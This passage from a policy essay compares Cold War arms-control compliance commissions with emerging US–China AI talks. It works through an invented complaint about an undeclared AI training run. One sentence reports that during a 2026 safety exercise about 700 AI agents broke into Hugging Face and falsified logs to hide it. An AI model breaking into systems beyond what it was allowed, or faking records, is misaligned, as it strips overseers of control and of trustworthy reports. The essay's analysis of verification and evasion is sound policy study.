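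The private talks also had some effect. Viktor Koltunov, who had represented Moscow on the commission, told Podvig in 2002 that the Soviet delegates had been forced to concede in the talks that the radar was poorly suited to tracking objects in space. This meant abandoning their main argument, but they had no authority to give up the radar.

### Whether the evidence could be shown

Anyone with a map and a photograph could see that the Krasnoyarsk radar was in the wrong place. The evidence about the 9M729 was much harder to share. Podvig and Woolf believe that the United States had convincing proof that the missile fired from a fixed launcher was the same as the one fired from a vehicle, but it never gave that proof to Russia or the public.

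The dispute over coded signals had the same difficulty. *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains why such signals cause more trouble than photographs. Encoding a radio signal is simple, while hiding a missile silo from a satellite takes elaborate camouflage. The signals also contain information that the other side has no treaty right to. Analysts needed the data to work out a missile's throw-weight, which SALT II limited, but the same data would help them estimate its accuracy, which SALT II did not limit. The Soviets therefore had an ordinary military reason to encode their signals.

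The SA-5 radar case shows that a government can settle a complaint without revealing its sources. Graybeal cited it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as a sensitive issue that the commissioners had discussed and clarified while protecting American intelligence. Public evidence, however, does not guarantee a settlement. Everyone knew that Russia had missed the deadline for a New START meeting, but the Americans still could not get Russia to meet.

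Podvig and Woolf put more weight on whether the two sides agree about the facts. Both governments knew where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, but they never agreed on what Russia had tested before it deployed the 9M729. This distinction is useful, but the lack of agreed facts may have been a result of Russia's unwillingness to settle rather than the reason the talks failed, since Russia knew what it had tested and could have told the Americans.

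### How the explanations fit together

What a government had to give up and how committed it was to the agreement explain more together than separately. A government will usually change its conduct if it would lose more by refusing than by giving way. The Soviets could switch off a radar for the sake of good relations over SALT, but they demolished an early-warning station only when a new treaty depended on it. Russia would have had to give up a useful missile to save the INF Treaty, which it had already thought of leaving. By late 2022 it seems to have cared less about New START than about its quarrel with Washington, so it refused even to meet.

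Privacy can shift that balance by making it less embarrassing to back down, as can good evidence, which makes it more embarrassing to keep denying the charge. But neither seems to have been enough when the accused government valued the disputed conduct more than the treaty.

An obvious weakness of this account is that it was easy to construct once the outcomes were known. Ten cases are also too few to separate four causes that often occurred together.

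### What former officials and scholars concluded

The most favourable assessments come from the men who ran the commission. Graybeal told the senators in 1979 that the Soviets would try to keep compliance questions from undermining the agreements as long as they thought SALT was in their interest. He did not believe they would sign an agreement they planned to break. Cheating would probably delay a weapon programme, make it more expensive, and leave the weapon less reliable because its designers could not test it in the best way. The Soviets would have to weigh these drawbacks, and the risk of exposure, against the military gain.

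Krasnoyarsk shows that his list was incomplete, because there the Soviets broke the rule partly to save money.

In a 1983 paper that Everard quotes, Buchheim and the political scientist Dan Caldwell said the commission succeeded partly because it stayed out of other matters between the two governments. They blamed its problems on policymakers higher up. That is probably true of the 1980s, but it is hard to test. If the commission gets credit for the successes and political leaders get the blame for the failures, no record could show that the commission was badly designed.

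Gloria Duffy, who directed the Stanford-sponsored project behind *Compliance and the future of arms control* (1988), thought the two governments had used only a small part of the commission's broad mandate, almost entirely for technical compliance questions and practical measures. Graybeal and Buchheim wanted the commission to do more, but Everard reports that the Soviets preferred to limit it to technical details, so the Americans could not have widened its role alone.

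In a separate study, Duffy and Loukiantzev found that the commission had resolved disputes productively except when political relations were at their most hostile. They make no such exception for the consultations under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a US–Soviet accord on avoiding dangerous encounters between the two navies, which they also describe as productive. But they suggest that states may have complied with their treaties somewhat less well in the 1980s. If so, the commission faced harder cases as well as worse relations, and it is difficult to tell which hindered its work more.

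### After detection, what?

The sceptical case predates the commissions. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection would not deter a government unless it also feared the consequences. He returned to the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) describes two ways the injured country could respond. It could restore the military balance that would have existed without the treaty, or it could go further and punish the violator. Iklé thought that restoring the balance would be a weak deterrent. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a cheat would gain if undetected and might end up no worse off than before if caught.

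Suppose a violator has a 90 per cent chance of getting caught and the only consequence is a return to the situation before the treaty. If it does not value the treaty, cheating still benefits it on average, because it keeps its gain one time in ten and loses nothing the other nine. Removing that incentive would require a penalty at least a ninth as large as the gain, and the violator would have to believe that the other side would impose it.

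Iklé doubted that the injured country would punish a violation. Doing so would mean spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race, and it might endanger other policies the country wanted to protect. His doubt proved right in 1985, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff refused to give up planned modernisation for extra programmes to punish Soviet violations.

The example also shows that Iklé's argument is weakest when the violator values the treaty, because the violator then loses something if the treaty collapses. Gorbachev wanted START, so the American refusal to conclude it was a penalty, and the United States did not have to build new weapons to impose it. Iklé's pessimism fits the 9M729 case better, because when the United States left the INF Treaty, it returned Russia to a situation that Russia had said it would accept.

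The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* objects instead that American officials accepted weaker verification standards in the SALT years partly because they assumed they could take complaints to the commission and get a satisfactory answer. If that is right, a commission could make an agreement less safe by making gaps in its verification look tolerable. But START I had both a commission and far stricter verification than SALT, so having a commission did not prevent governments from demanding inspections.

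### What is missing from the record

Seven of the disputes in the table were American complaints and only two were Soviet or Russian. Podvig and Woolf acknowledge that they leave out the complaints Moscow raised, though they expect their conclusions to hold for those too. The dispute over the Minuteman shelters supports those conclusions, but the long dispute over converted launchers and bombers shows that both sides could want a treaty and still not settle a complaint.

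Much of the record is also secret. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it had received a top-secret account, dated 20 July 1979, of every compliance question either side had raised. The public had only a much shorter report. According to Duffy, researchers can piece together how the commission worked only from scattered evidence and participants' memories.

Even basic dates are uncertain. Everard says the United States questioned the Soviets about the launch-control silos in June 1973, a few months after spotting new ones. Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, said that nobody raised a compliance issue in the commission until early 1975. Senator Gordon Humphrey, a critic of SALT, dated the first silos to 1970 and accused the government of taking seven years to resolve the matter. The United States waited about six months at most before raising the silos by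 Everard's dates, and one to two years by Graybeal's.

The choice of cases also distorts the comparison. In the 1970s American officials screened their suspicions before raising them, partly to protect intelligence sources, so the questions they took to Geneva may have been easier to settle than those they held back. The best-known cases from the 1980s come largely from public reports of Soviet violations, which naturally feature disputes that private talks had failed to end. Some of the apparent decline between the two decades may reflect which cases became public.

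Research on other treaties offers limited help. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) notes that the literature on compliance is somewhat smaller than that on negotiation and verification, and that even fewer studies explain why governments choose not to comply.

Nobody can know how these disputes would have gone without a commission. Ambassadors might have asked about the silos and received the same answer, and the Soviets might have stopped using the SA-5 radar anyway. The closest thing to a test is the thirteen years in which the INF commission did not meet. Russia began testing the 9M729 during that gap, but inspections had already ended and relations were getting worse, so the missing meetings are only one possible reason the treaty failed.

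## US–China channels and draft AI agreements today

The United States and China have no treaty that limits artificial intelligence. By late 2026 they had a dialogue about its risks, a promised channel for AI incidents, and an understanding about military use that one American official had described on television. A private commission could grow out of these arrangements, but they contain almost no commitments that either government could accuse the other of breaking.

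### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They reached no agreement, and no second round followed under President Joe Biden. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

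The two countries took up AI again in their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of economic consultations in the United States. The ministry evidently meant the first within those consultations. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue.

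Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Each government instead published its own list of results.

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents", with the next exchange in the dialogue "by November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and puts the next exchange "in November".

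Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

The disagreement over names does little harm while the two sides are only exchanging views, but it would matter in a binding text. If the text used "superintelligence", which researchers usually reserve for systems far more capable than people, a government could argue that an incident involving an ordinary model fell outside the agreement. The Soviets could argue similarly in the 1970s that nobody had agreed on what a "heavy" missile was.

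### An incident channel without agreed incidents

In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

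Analysts disagree about what should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

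Triolo's version would cover more incidents than Chan's. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a similar group of agents broke into a Chinese company without damaging anything, the break-in would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.

China would also need to know whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. China may be unable to tell from the intrusion alone which of these occurred, and an American assurance that it was an accident would help only if China believed it.

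A warning channel therefore covers only part of what a commission does. It lets a government report an incident that it knows about and is willing to admit, but a compliance complaint usually starts with something the accused government has not admitted. Neither side said in its September statement whether the channel can carry questions as well as warnings, or whether the recipient must answer.

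Both proposed triggers would also miss the conduct that an AI agreement might limit. A secret training run larger than the agreed maximum would be a serious violation even if it harmed nobody and involved no break-in.

Even a channel limited to warnings would need preparation. Triolo says each government would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and they would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

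### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear from public reports whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. EconoTimes described the talks as still due on 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). News reports of Bessent's 20 November remarks about the trip mention the dialogue's creation but no new session.

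Other US–China bodies did meet that month, and their meetings became public. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes the military meetings, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the trade meeting.

| Body | Subject | Latest reported meeting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
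| AI dialogue | Risks and benefits of AI | September 2026, within the trade talks | Global Times |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement working group | Unsafe encounters between the two militaries | 18–20 November 2026, Shanghai | The Korea Times |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | Military crises | 2–3 November 2026, Washington | The Korea Times |
| Board of Trade | Tariffs and market access | 13 November 2026, by video | The Straits Times |

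The lack of an announcement suggests that the AI dialogue was delayed, but the two sides could have met quietly or counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue.

Bessent reported one result from Shenzhen, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the closest thing the two countries have to a rule on AI beyond nuclear weapons.

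Bessent's version would be very hard to enforce because he did not define "major" or "involved", and satellite images cannot show whether an officer reviewed an AI system's recommendation before approving an attack. The Chinese account in Global Times says Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer. Until both governments publish the same text, China could treat Bessent's version as a unilateral American statement.

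The trade dispute could also disrupt the dialogue. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The leaders still met three days later. But the AI talks began inside the economic consultations, and the trade truce those consultations produced lasts only until 10 January 2027. If either side left the consultations over tariffs or chips, the AI dialogue could easily end too.

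Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. He says in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts looks like an effort to make relations more durable. The history of the oldest military channel gives some support to both views.

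### How the maritime channel has fared

The American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. Under it, officers from both sides meet to discuss how their ships and aircraft can operate safely near each other. Like the Standing Consultative Commission, it has no judge and depends on both sides attending, but it has no arms limits to oversee.

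The agreement did not prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing, and China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. Diplomats negotiated their release, and the two militaries discussed the accident under the agreement only later that year.

In December 2020 Chinese officers did not attend a scheduled video meeting. The Americans accused China of failing to honour the agreement, while the Chinese navy said the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda. The Standing Consultative Commission had avoided disputes over the agenda by letting either commissioner raise any relevant subject.

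China shut the channel completely in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In response, China cancelled the maritime meetings and two other military dialogues. The visit had nothing to do with safety at sea, but cancelling a meeting was an easy and visible way to protest. Russia did much the same when it called off the New START session in Cairo that November.

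In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years. Suspending the meetings removed a place where officers could have discussed individual encounters. It did not start the pattern, since the count began in late 2021, before the suspension.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks, and the maritime working group met in Honolulu the following April, about twenty months after the cancellation. In November 2026 it met in Shanghai, where operators from both sides discussed unsafe encounters. The channel still depends on the two heads of state; the Chinese navy said the Shanghai meeting was meant to carry out what they had agreed.

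American indecision can delay such arrangements too. In September China's Foreign Ministry said the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but they had not finished it by early December. The Korea Times attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

An AI channel that either side can suspend would probably follow a similar pattern. It might reopen after a political quarrel, but several generations of AI models could be released during a twenty-month gap. If an agreement required the two sides to meet by a fixed date, refusing would at least be a breach, as it was under New START.

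A simple warning line may last longer than a forum for complaints. The emergency line between the American and Russian militaries, for example, stayed open after Russia stopped attending the New START commission. Each side benefits from hearing that an accident is not an attack, but a government accused of cheating gains much less from attending a meeting about the accusation.

### Draft agreements and their provisions for complaints

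Researchers have written proposals that go much further than anything the two governments have discussed in public. One of the most detailed is a draft agreement that the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. MIRI believes that building superintelligence too soon could cause human extinction. Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs, restrict some research and monitor advanced AI chips.

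The draft starts with a small group that would have a central organisation. A joint technical body would oversee verification, including inspections of suspected violations. A government with a concern would first ask the other government for clarification, and could then go to the coalition's council. The first step resembles the practice in Geneva, but the council would involve other governments, which might make it harder for the accused side to back down quietly. The draft also allows members to take protective action against dangerous AI development, so a complaint could have much graver consequences than it did in the 1970s.

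In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker concluded that verifying rules on large-scale AI development could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements, provided that governments prepared. They would need ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete verification system whose gaps they could close quickly once the political will existed.

In 2025 Baker and four colleagues described six largely independent ways to check such rules, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Many of these tools did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford examined similar methods that year. This research suits a two-sided agreement or a wider one because it mainly concerns how to establish the facts. It offers much less guidance on what two governments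 should do when they disagree about what the facts mean.

In this research, confidentiality mostly means that an inspector can confirm how a company used its chips without learning its code, data or model. The arms control commissions needed that kind of protection too, as the dispute over covered warheads showed, but they also kept the two sides' arguments about compliance private.

Other proposals rely on an international agency or network:

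- In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, for superintelligence projects.
- Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whether countries met international AI standards. Other countries would limit trade in AI products and components with those that failed.
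- In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit the most powerful models and could order a pause.

These designs would provide the neutral judgment that Washington and Moscow never had. But the United States and China would have to accept decisions they could not veto, or at least findings they did not control, and they have given little sign of wanting to.

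None of these proposals appears to specify a confidential commission where two or a few governments would raise compliance questions and settle them by consent. The omission is understandable, since a complaints procedure is of little use if nobody can check whether the rules are being followed. But Baker's incomplete system would need a body to agree on new procedures as gaps appeared, as the Standing Consultative Commission did for missile silos and the START I commission did for warhead covers.

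## How a private commission could handle complaints about AI

A compliance commission needs rules to apply, and some analysts doubt that the United States and China should agree on any. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to exchange technical best practices without negotiating an arms-control-style deal. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that a government could stay in an AI treaty while secretly developing the systems it forbids. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls a single arms control treaty an unlikely result of the next year or two of talks.

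Still, two rivals could start with one narrow rule. Suppose Country A and Country B promise to notify each other of any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run builds an AI model by performing calculations, or operations, on data. The invented case below shows how quickly a commission would have to work and what it would need to find out.

### An invented complaint

Suppose Country A's satellites photograph a new building in Country B with enough power lines and cooling equipment for about 300 megawatts. B has not given notice of any large training run. The rule covers training runs, not buildings, so the building alone doesn't violate it. The 1972 charter let either side raise ambiguous situations of this kind.

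Suppose the building holds 200,000 AI chips, the number reported in 2025 for Colossus, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity.

- Speed of the site: 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- Time to reach the limit: 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 million seconds
- In days: 1,250,000 ÷ 86,400 = about 14.5

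The true time could easily be shorter or longer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about one kilowatt for each chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. At that rate, 300 megawatts could run 300,000 chips, which would pass the limit in under ten days. If the run used only 20 per cent of the original site's capacity, it would take 29 days.

The table applies the old commissions' deadlines to this site. It assumes that the run starts on the day A asks for a meeting, and that A proposes to meet a week later.

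| Procedure | Latest day the session opens | Operations by then, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| START I special session | Day 17 | 1.2 times |
| New START session | Day 52 | 3.6 times |
| Next twice-yearly session, if the last has just ended | About day 180 | 12.4 times |

Even the START I emergency procedure could start too late. A's best chance is to ask about the site while B is still constructing the building, which takes months. But the United States spent nearly two years deciding how to raise its concerns about the SS-19 missile, and in that time this site could finish about fifty runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

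The limit on training runs matters as much as the deadline. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI, four of which limit the size of training runs. The strictest would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the invented site would reach in about three and a half hours. Two others set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take it 145 days. The higher limit would give delegates time to discuss a run while it was still legal, but under the lower one they could discuss it only after it had passed the limit, unless they had settled what the building was for before anyone switched it on.

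### Calling a meeting

Either government should be able to call a session without the other's consent, as in all the earlier commissions. START I offers the best model for urgent cases, but the deadlines should be shorter. The government that receives a question might have two days to acknowledge it and five to answer it, and the delegates might meet within a week.

An AI commission could handle complaints largely by message. The START I protocol, as published by the U.S. State Department, let commissioners write to each other between sessions to resolve unclear situations, and governments could send their requests through permanent communications centres in their capitals. An AI commission would need a similar link, with technical staff on duty who could understand questions about chips.

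Delegates need time to learn the facts and get instructions. In June 1974 the Soviet commissioner could not accept one paragraph about submarines until Moscow replied. If the deadlines are too short, B will send an answer with no useful information. It would be more realistic to set a short deadline for basic facts, such as the number of chips, and a longer one for a settlement. Each side could also have a yearly quota of urgent requests, so that neither could take up the other's experts' time with trivial ones.

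Regular sessions would still be useful. The INF commission met only on request and went thirteen years without meeting. START I sessions had to go ahead no matter how few questions were on the agenda. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from the US–China maritime talks that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

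### What stays private

START I's confidentiality rules would suit an AI commission fairly well. Under them, the two sides kept their arguments private but could publish any agreements they reached. An AI agreement could add Reagan's 1987 rule, under which the United States published a complaint only after raising it with the other side. It could also let each government brief a few legislators on open complaints and publish its own conclusion once a dispute had lasted, say, two months. That would partly answer Senator Muskie's objection that the public heard detailed accusations and only vague reassurance.

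If a private firm owns the site, B has to tell the firm about A's question in order to answer it, and the firm's staff may disclose it. Godek and Elmgren want industry representatives in the working groups of a US–China dialogue, which makes sense for sharing lessons from accidents. If they also took part in handling complaints, however, an engineer from one of A's AI companies could inspect a competitor's data centre. Government experts should carry out the visits, and the companies should see only what they need to answer questions about their own sites.

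### Who writes the definitions

The two sides would need to agree on how to count operations towards a limit of 10²⁶. B might train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, then continue training it twice more with the same amount. Each run is below the limit, but together they use 1.2 × 10²⁶. Chips also work faster when they use less precise numbers, so the two sides would have to decide whether a less precise operation counts as much as a more precise one. One of the cost estimates in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a speed of nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the H100, about twice the figure used above.

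The dispute over the SS-19 shows the danger of leaving such terms undefined. The Standing Consultative Commission did better with "dismantled", which it defined by listing the steps for taking a silo apart. An AI commission could write counting rules in the same way. It could also deal with problems in the equipment used to check compliance with those rules. When the New START commission arranged demonstrations of playback machines for missile-test recordings, any unresolved questions were to go back to the commission, according to the U.S. Department of Defense text.

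The commission should not have the power to change the limit, just as the New START commission could not alter substantive rights or obligations. An AI agreement should define in advance what counts as a clarification and what counts as an amendment, because Congress and the executive branch spent years arguing over which of these the 1997 ABM texts were.

Both sides would also need officials who understand the subject. Asia Society reports that China has many agencies with an interest in AI but no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems. It describes the American evaluation process, which began with an executive order in June 2026, as voluntary and incomplete. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend sending both senior officials and technical experts, and cite the stalled Geneva talks of 2024 as a warning. The early commission's delegations included both groups.

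### When a government stays away

An AI agreement should set a deadline for meetings, as New START did, so that a missed meeting is a breach. Governments may still offer excuses. When Russia called off the Cairo session in November 2022, its deputy foreign minister told reporters that "this is not a cancellation, but a postponement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible*. If the agreement sets a deadline, postponing a meeting past that date is a breach even if the government doesn't call it a cancellation.

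Baker and colleagues suggest a stronger rule, under which an agreement could define refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation and the other side could presume that it was hiding a more serious one. Treating refusal as a violation is sensible, but the presumption is risky because B may have an ordinary reason to keep foreigners out of a building, such as military work that the agreement does not cover. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that a state would attract suspicion if it refused to allow underwater listening devices or regular surveys by underwater drones. Suspicion would justify more questions and closer monitoring, but it would not show what the chips were doing.

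If B stayed away, A could also withhold its own notices until B returned. The United States tried something similar under New START, but it did not bring Russia back. Under an AI agreement, withholding notices would leave both governments knowing less about each other's training runs.

### After deadlock

Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how signatories would resolve disputes to later research. Baker and colleagues say a little more in an appendix on ambiguous evidence. They cite studies of arms control that found permanent consultative commissions helpful for requests for clarification, then list stronger steps:

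1. The investigating side concentrates its analysts and checks on the suspect site or company.
2. It uses methods that the agreement would not normally allow, such as letting people examine records that only automated programs would otherwise see.
3. In an extreme case, it demands that the other side switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
4. It applies part of a penalty, to discourage a government from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove.

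A consent-based commission could not order any of these steps, but the two governments could agree on some of them beforehand. The pause would be the most useful because it would keep the disputed activity from advancing while the complaint was being handled. Arms control offers modest precedents for this. In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to hold back new submarines until it had cleared its backlog of old launchers. In 1990 a railcar carrying a missile waited eight days at Votkinsk while the two governments argued about the X-ray machine.

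A pause at the invented site would cost much more than a delayed railcar. In one calculation, Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour to use. At that price, 200,000 idle chips would cost 200,000 × 24 × $2 = $9.6 million a day. A might complain just to slow a competitor down, so the agreement could limit each pause to a week, allow only a few a year, and make the complaining side pay if the visit found nothing wrong.

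The agreement should also say when the private stage ends. START I limited a special session to 30 days, whereas the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years. After the deadline, the complaining country could drop the matter, make it public, take countermeasures or leave the agreement, as the United States could.

### A third or fourth member

Suppose Country C and Country D join. If all four governments had to approve every technical rule, any one of them could block the work by doing nothing, as any party could with the ABM texts of 1997. START I avoided this by treating 30 days of silence as consent. The same period would suit AI counting rules, but urgent measures would need a shorter one because the hypothetical site could complete two runs in 30 days.

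Complaints should stay between the government that asks and the government that answers. Under START I, all five parties received every request and could attend the special sessions. An AI commission might tell the other members only that a complaint exists, because each additional reader makes a leak more likely and makes it harder for the government answering the complaint to back down quietly. START I also did not let the four post-Soviet states call special sessions about each other. An AI agreement should let any member call a session about any other, since any of them could host a large data centre.

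Smaller members may lack experts. START I let a post-Soviet state authorise another to represent it at a session by sending a diplomatic note that gave the subject and duration. C could do the same for routine meetings. But if a company from A built a data centre in C, C itself should have to answer complaints about it, since only C could let inspectors in.

### The question and the possible answers

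Country A's question might read:

> Our government has observed a large facility, apparently a data centre, at the attached location. We have received no notice of a training run there. Please tell us the facility's purpose, the number and type of AI chips it contains, the date they began operating, and whether any run there has used or will use more than 10²⁶ operations. We propose that our experts visit within seven days, or that you suggest another method. We are not alleging a violation.

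The question leaves out A's estimate of 300 megawatts. This protects A's intelligence and makes it harder for B to invent an answer that fits. If B says the building holds 50,000 chips, A can work out that they would need perhaps 50 to 75 megawatts, and ask what the rest of the power is for. B could give several answers, and even a false one would give A something to check, as the Soviet story about tracking spacecraft did.

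| B's answer | Evidence that could support it | Doubt that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| It is a cryptocurrency mine | A visit that finds specialised mining machines, which cannot train AI models | B could replace the machines later |
| It runs finished AI models for customers | Records of power use and network traffic; a sample of the work that experts repeat | Some of the chips may also have trained a model |
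| It has done several runs, all below the limit | Logs of each run, and a check on whether one continued another | Whether linked runs count as one |
| The chips are not working yet | Infrared images and power readings | A would have to keep checking |
| A company started a large run without telling B | A late notice, a pause and the company's records | Whether B knew |
| It is a military site and closed to visitors | Very little without access | Almost everything |

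The first answer is more plausible than it may sound. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 megawatts. A visit could show in an afternoon whether the answer is true.

It would be harder to establish what AI chips had done before the experts arrived. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder for everything that goes in and out of a data centre. It stores a time-stamped code for each piece of data, but not the data itself. If a question arises later, the operator shows that the work it declared matches the codes. The method does not cover undeclared sites, and at the invented site it would cover only work done after the two sides installed the recorder.

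For the earlier period, A's experts would depend on B's records, interviews with staff and a simple calculation. Even at full capacity, the 200,000 chips would need 5.8 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. If infrared images and electricity records showed that the chips had started work less than five days earlier, the site could not yet have passed the limit, and B would not have to show anyone its code. If the chips had been working for three months, the calculation could not rule out a violation.

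### What satellites cannot see

Satellites could count silos, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing. The early commission had a similar problem with the launch-control silos, and START I inspectors could not see the warheads beneath their covers. In both cases the two sides found other evidence. Satellites would also be unlikely to miss a building the size of the invented site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, citing a test in which a computer program identified every site above that size from satellite images and missed every one below it.

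A silo, however, usually keeps the purpose it was built for, while the operators of a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model overnight, so an explanation that was true when B gave it may soon be false. The United States could accept the Soviet answer about the silos and then watch for construction work, but A would need recorders or frequent visits to rely on B's answer.

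Hidden sites are a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a government concealing a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-class chips. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips would pass the limit in 29 days and 10,000 in about nine and a half months. They estimate that researchers could not account for around a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* adds that satellites might not recognise work on an undersea site if the builders laid its cable before verification began. R Street's worry about secret cheating is therefore reasonable, and a commission does little to address it, because A cannot complain about a site it has not found.

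### Companies and copied models

In the missile disputes, the governments owned the weapons and could find out what their own armed forces were doing. For AI, the facts may be on a private company's computers. A government can reduce this problem by requiring companies to report large runs and keep records, and by penalizing false reports or records. Baker and colleagues also propose protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff. Even government ownership did not guarantee that leaders got honest information, since Shevardnadze claimed that Soviet leaders had taken time to learn the truth about Krasnoyarsk.

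Even so, B's commissioner might pass on a company's false statement in good faith. A would then have to decide whether B's government was dishonest or misinformed, and the right response would differ. A misinformed government might welcome help investigating the company.

A violation involving a trained model is harder to correct because the model is a set of files that can be copied. The Soviets could scrap 41 launchers, and the United States could check the empty silos by satellite. But B could delete one copy of a model in front of inspectors and keep another on a few hard drives, and the inspectors could not prove that it had kept none.

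The best reply is that a model is of little use without chips to run it. Baker and colleagues point out that computing equipment is easier to track than data or algorithms because it is specialised and takes up a lot of space. A settlement could therefore restrict where B used the model at scale and require safety tests first. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so small-scale use would be hard to detect. B might also keep what its researchers had learned. Iklé's cheat, who gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if caught, would do even better with a model than with a missile. This is a strong reason to ask questions before a training run finishes, even if that causes some unnecessary pauses.

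### A limit that goes out of date

Koopmanschap and Barten name two trends that would weaken an agreement. The first is that AI developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. The second is that better chips and new methods for training across distant sites let developers fit the same amount of computing into smaller places.

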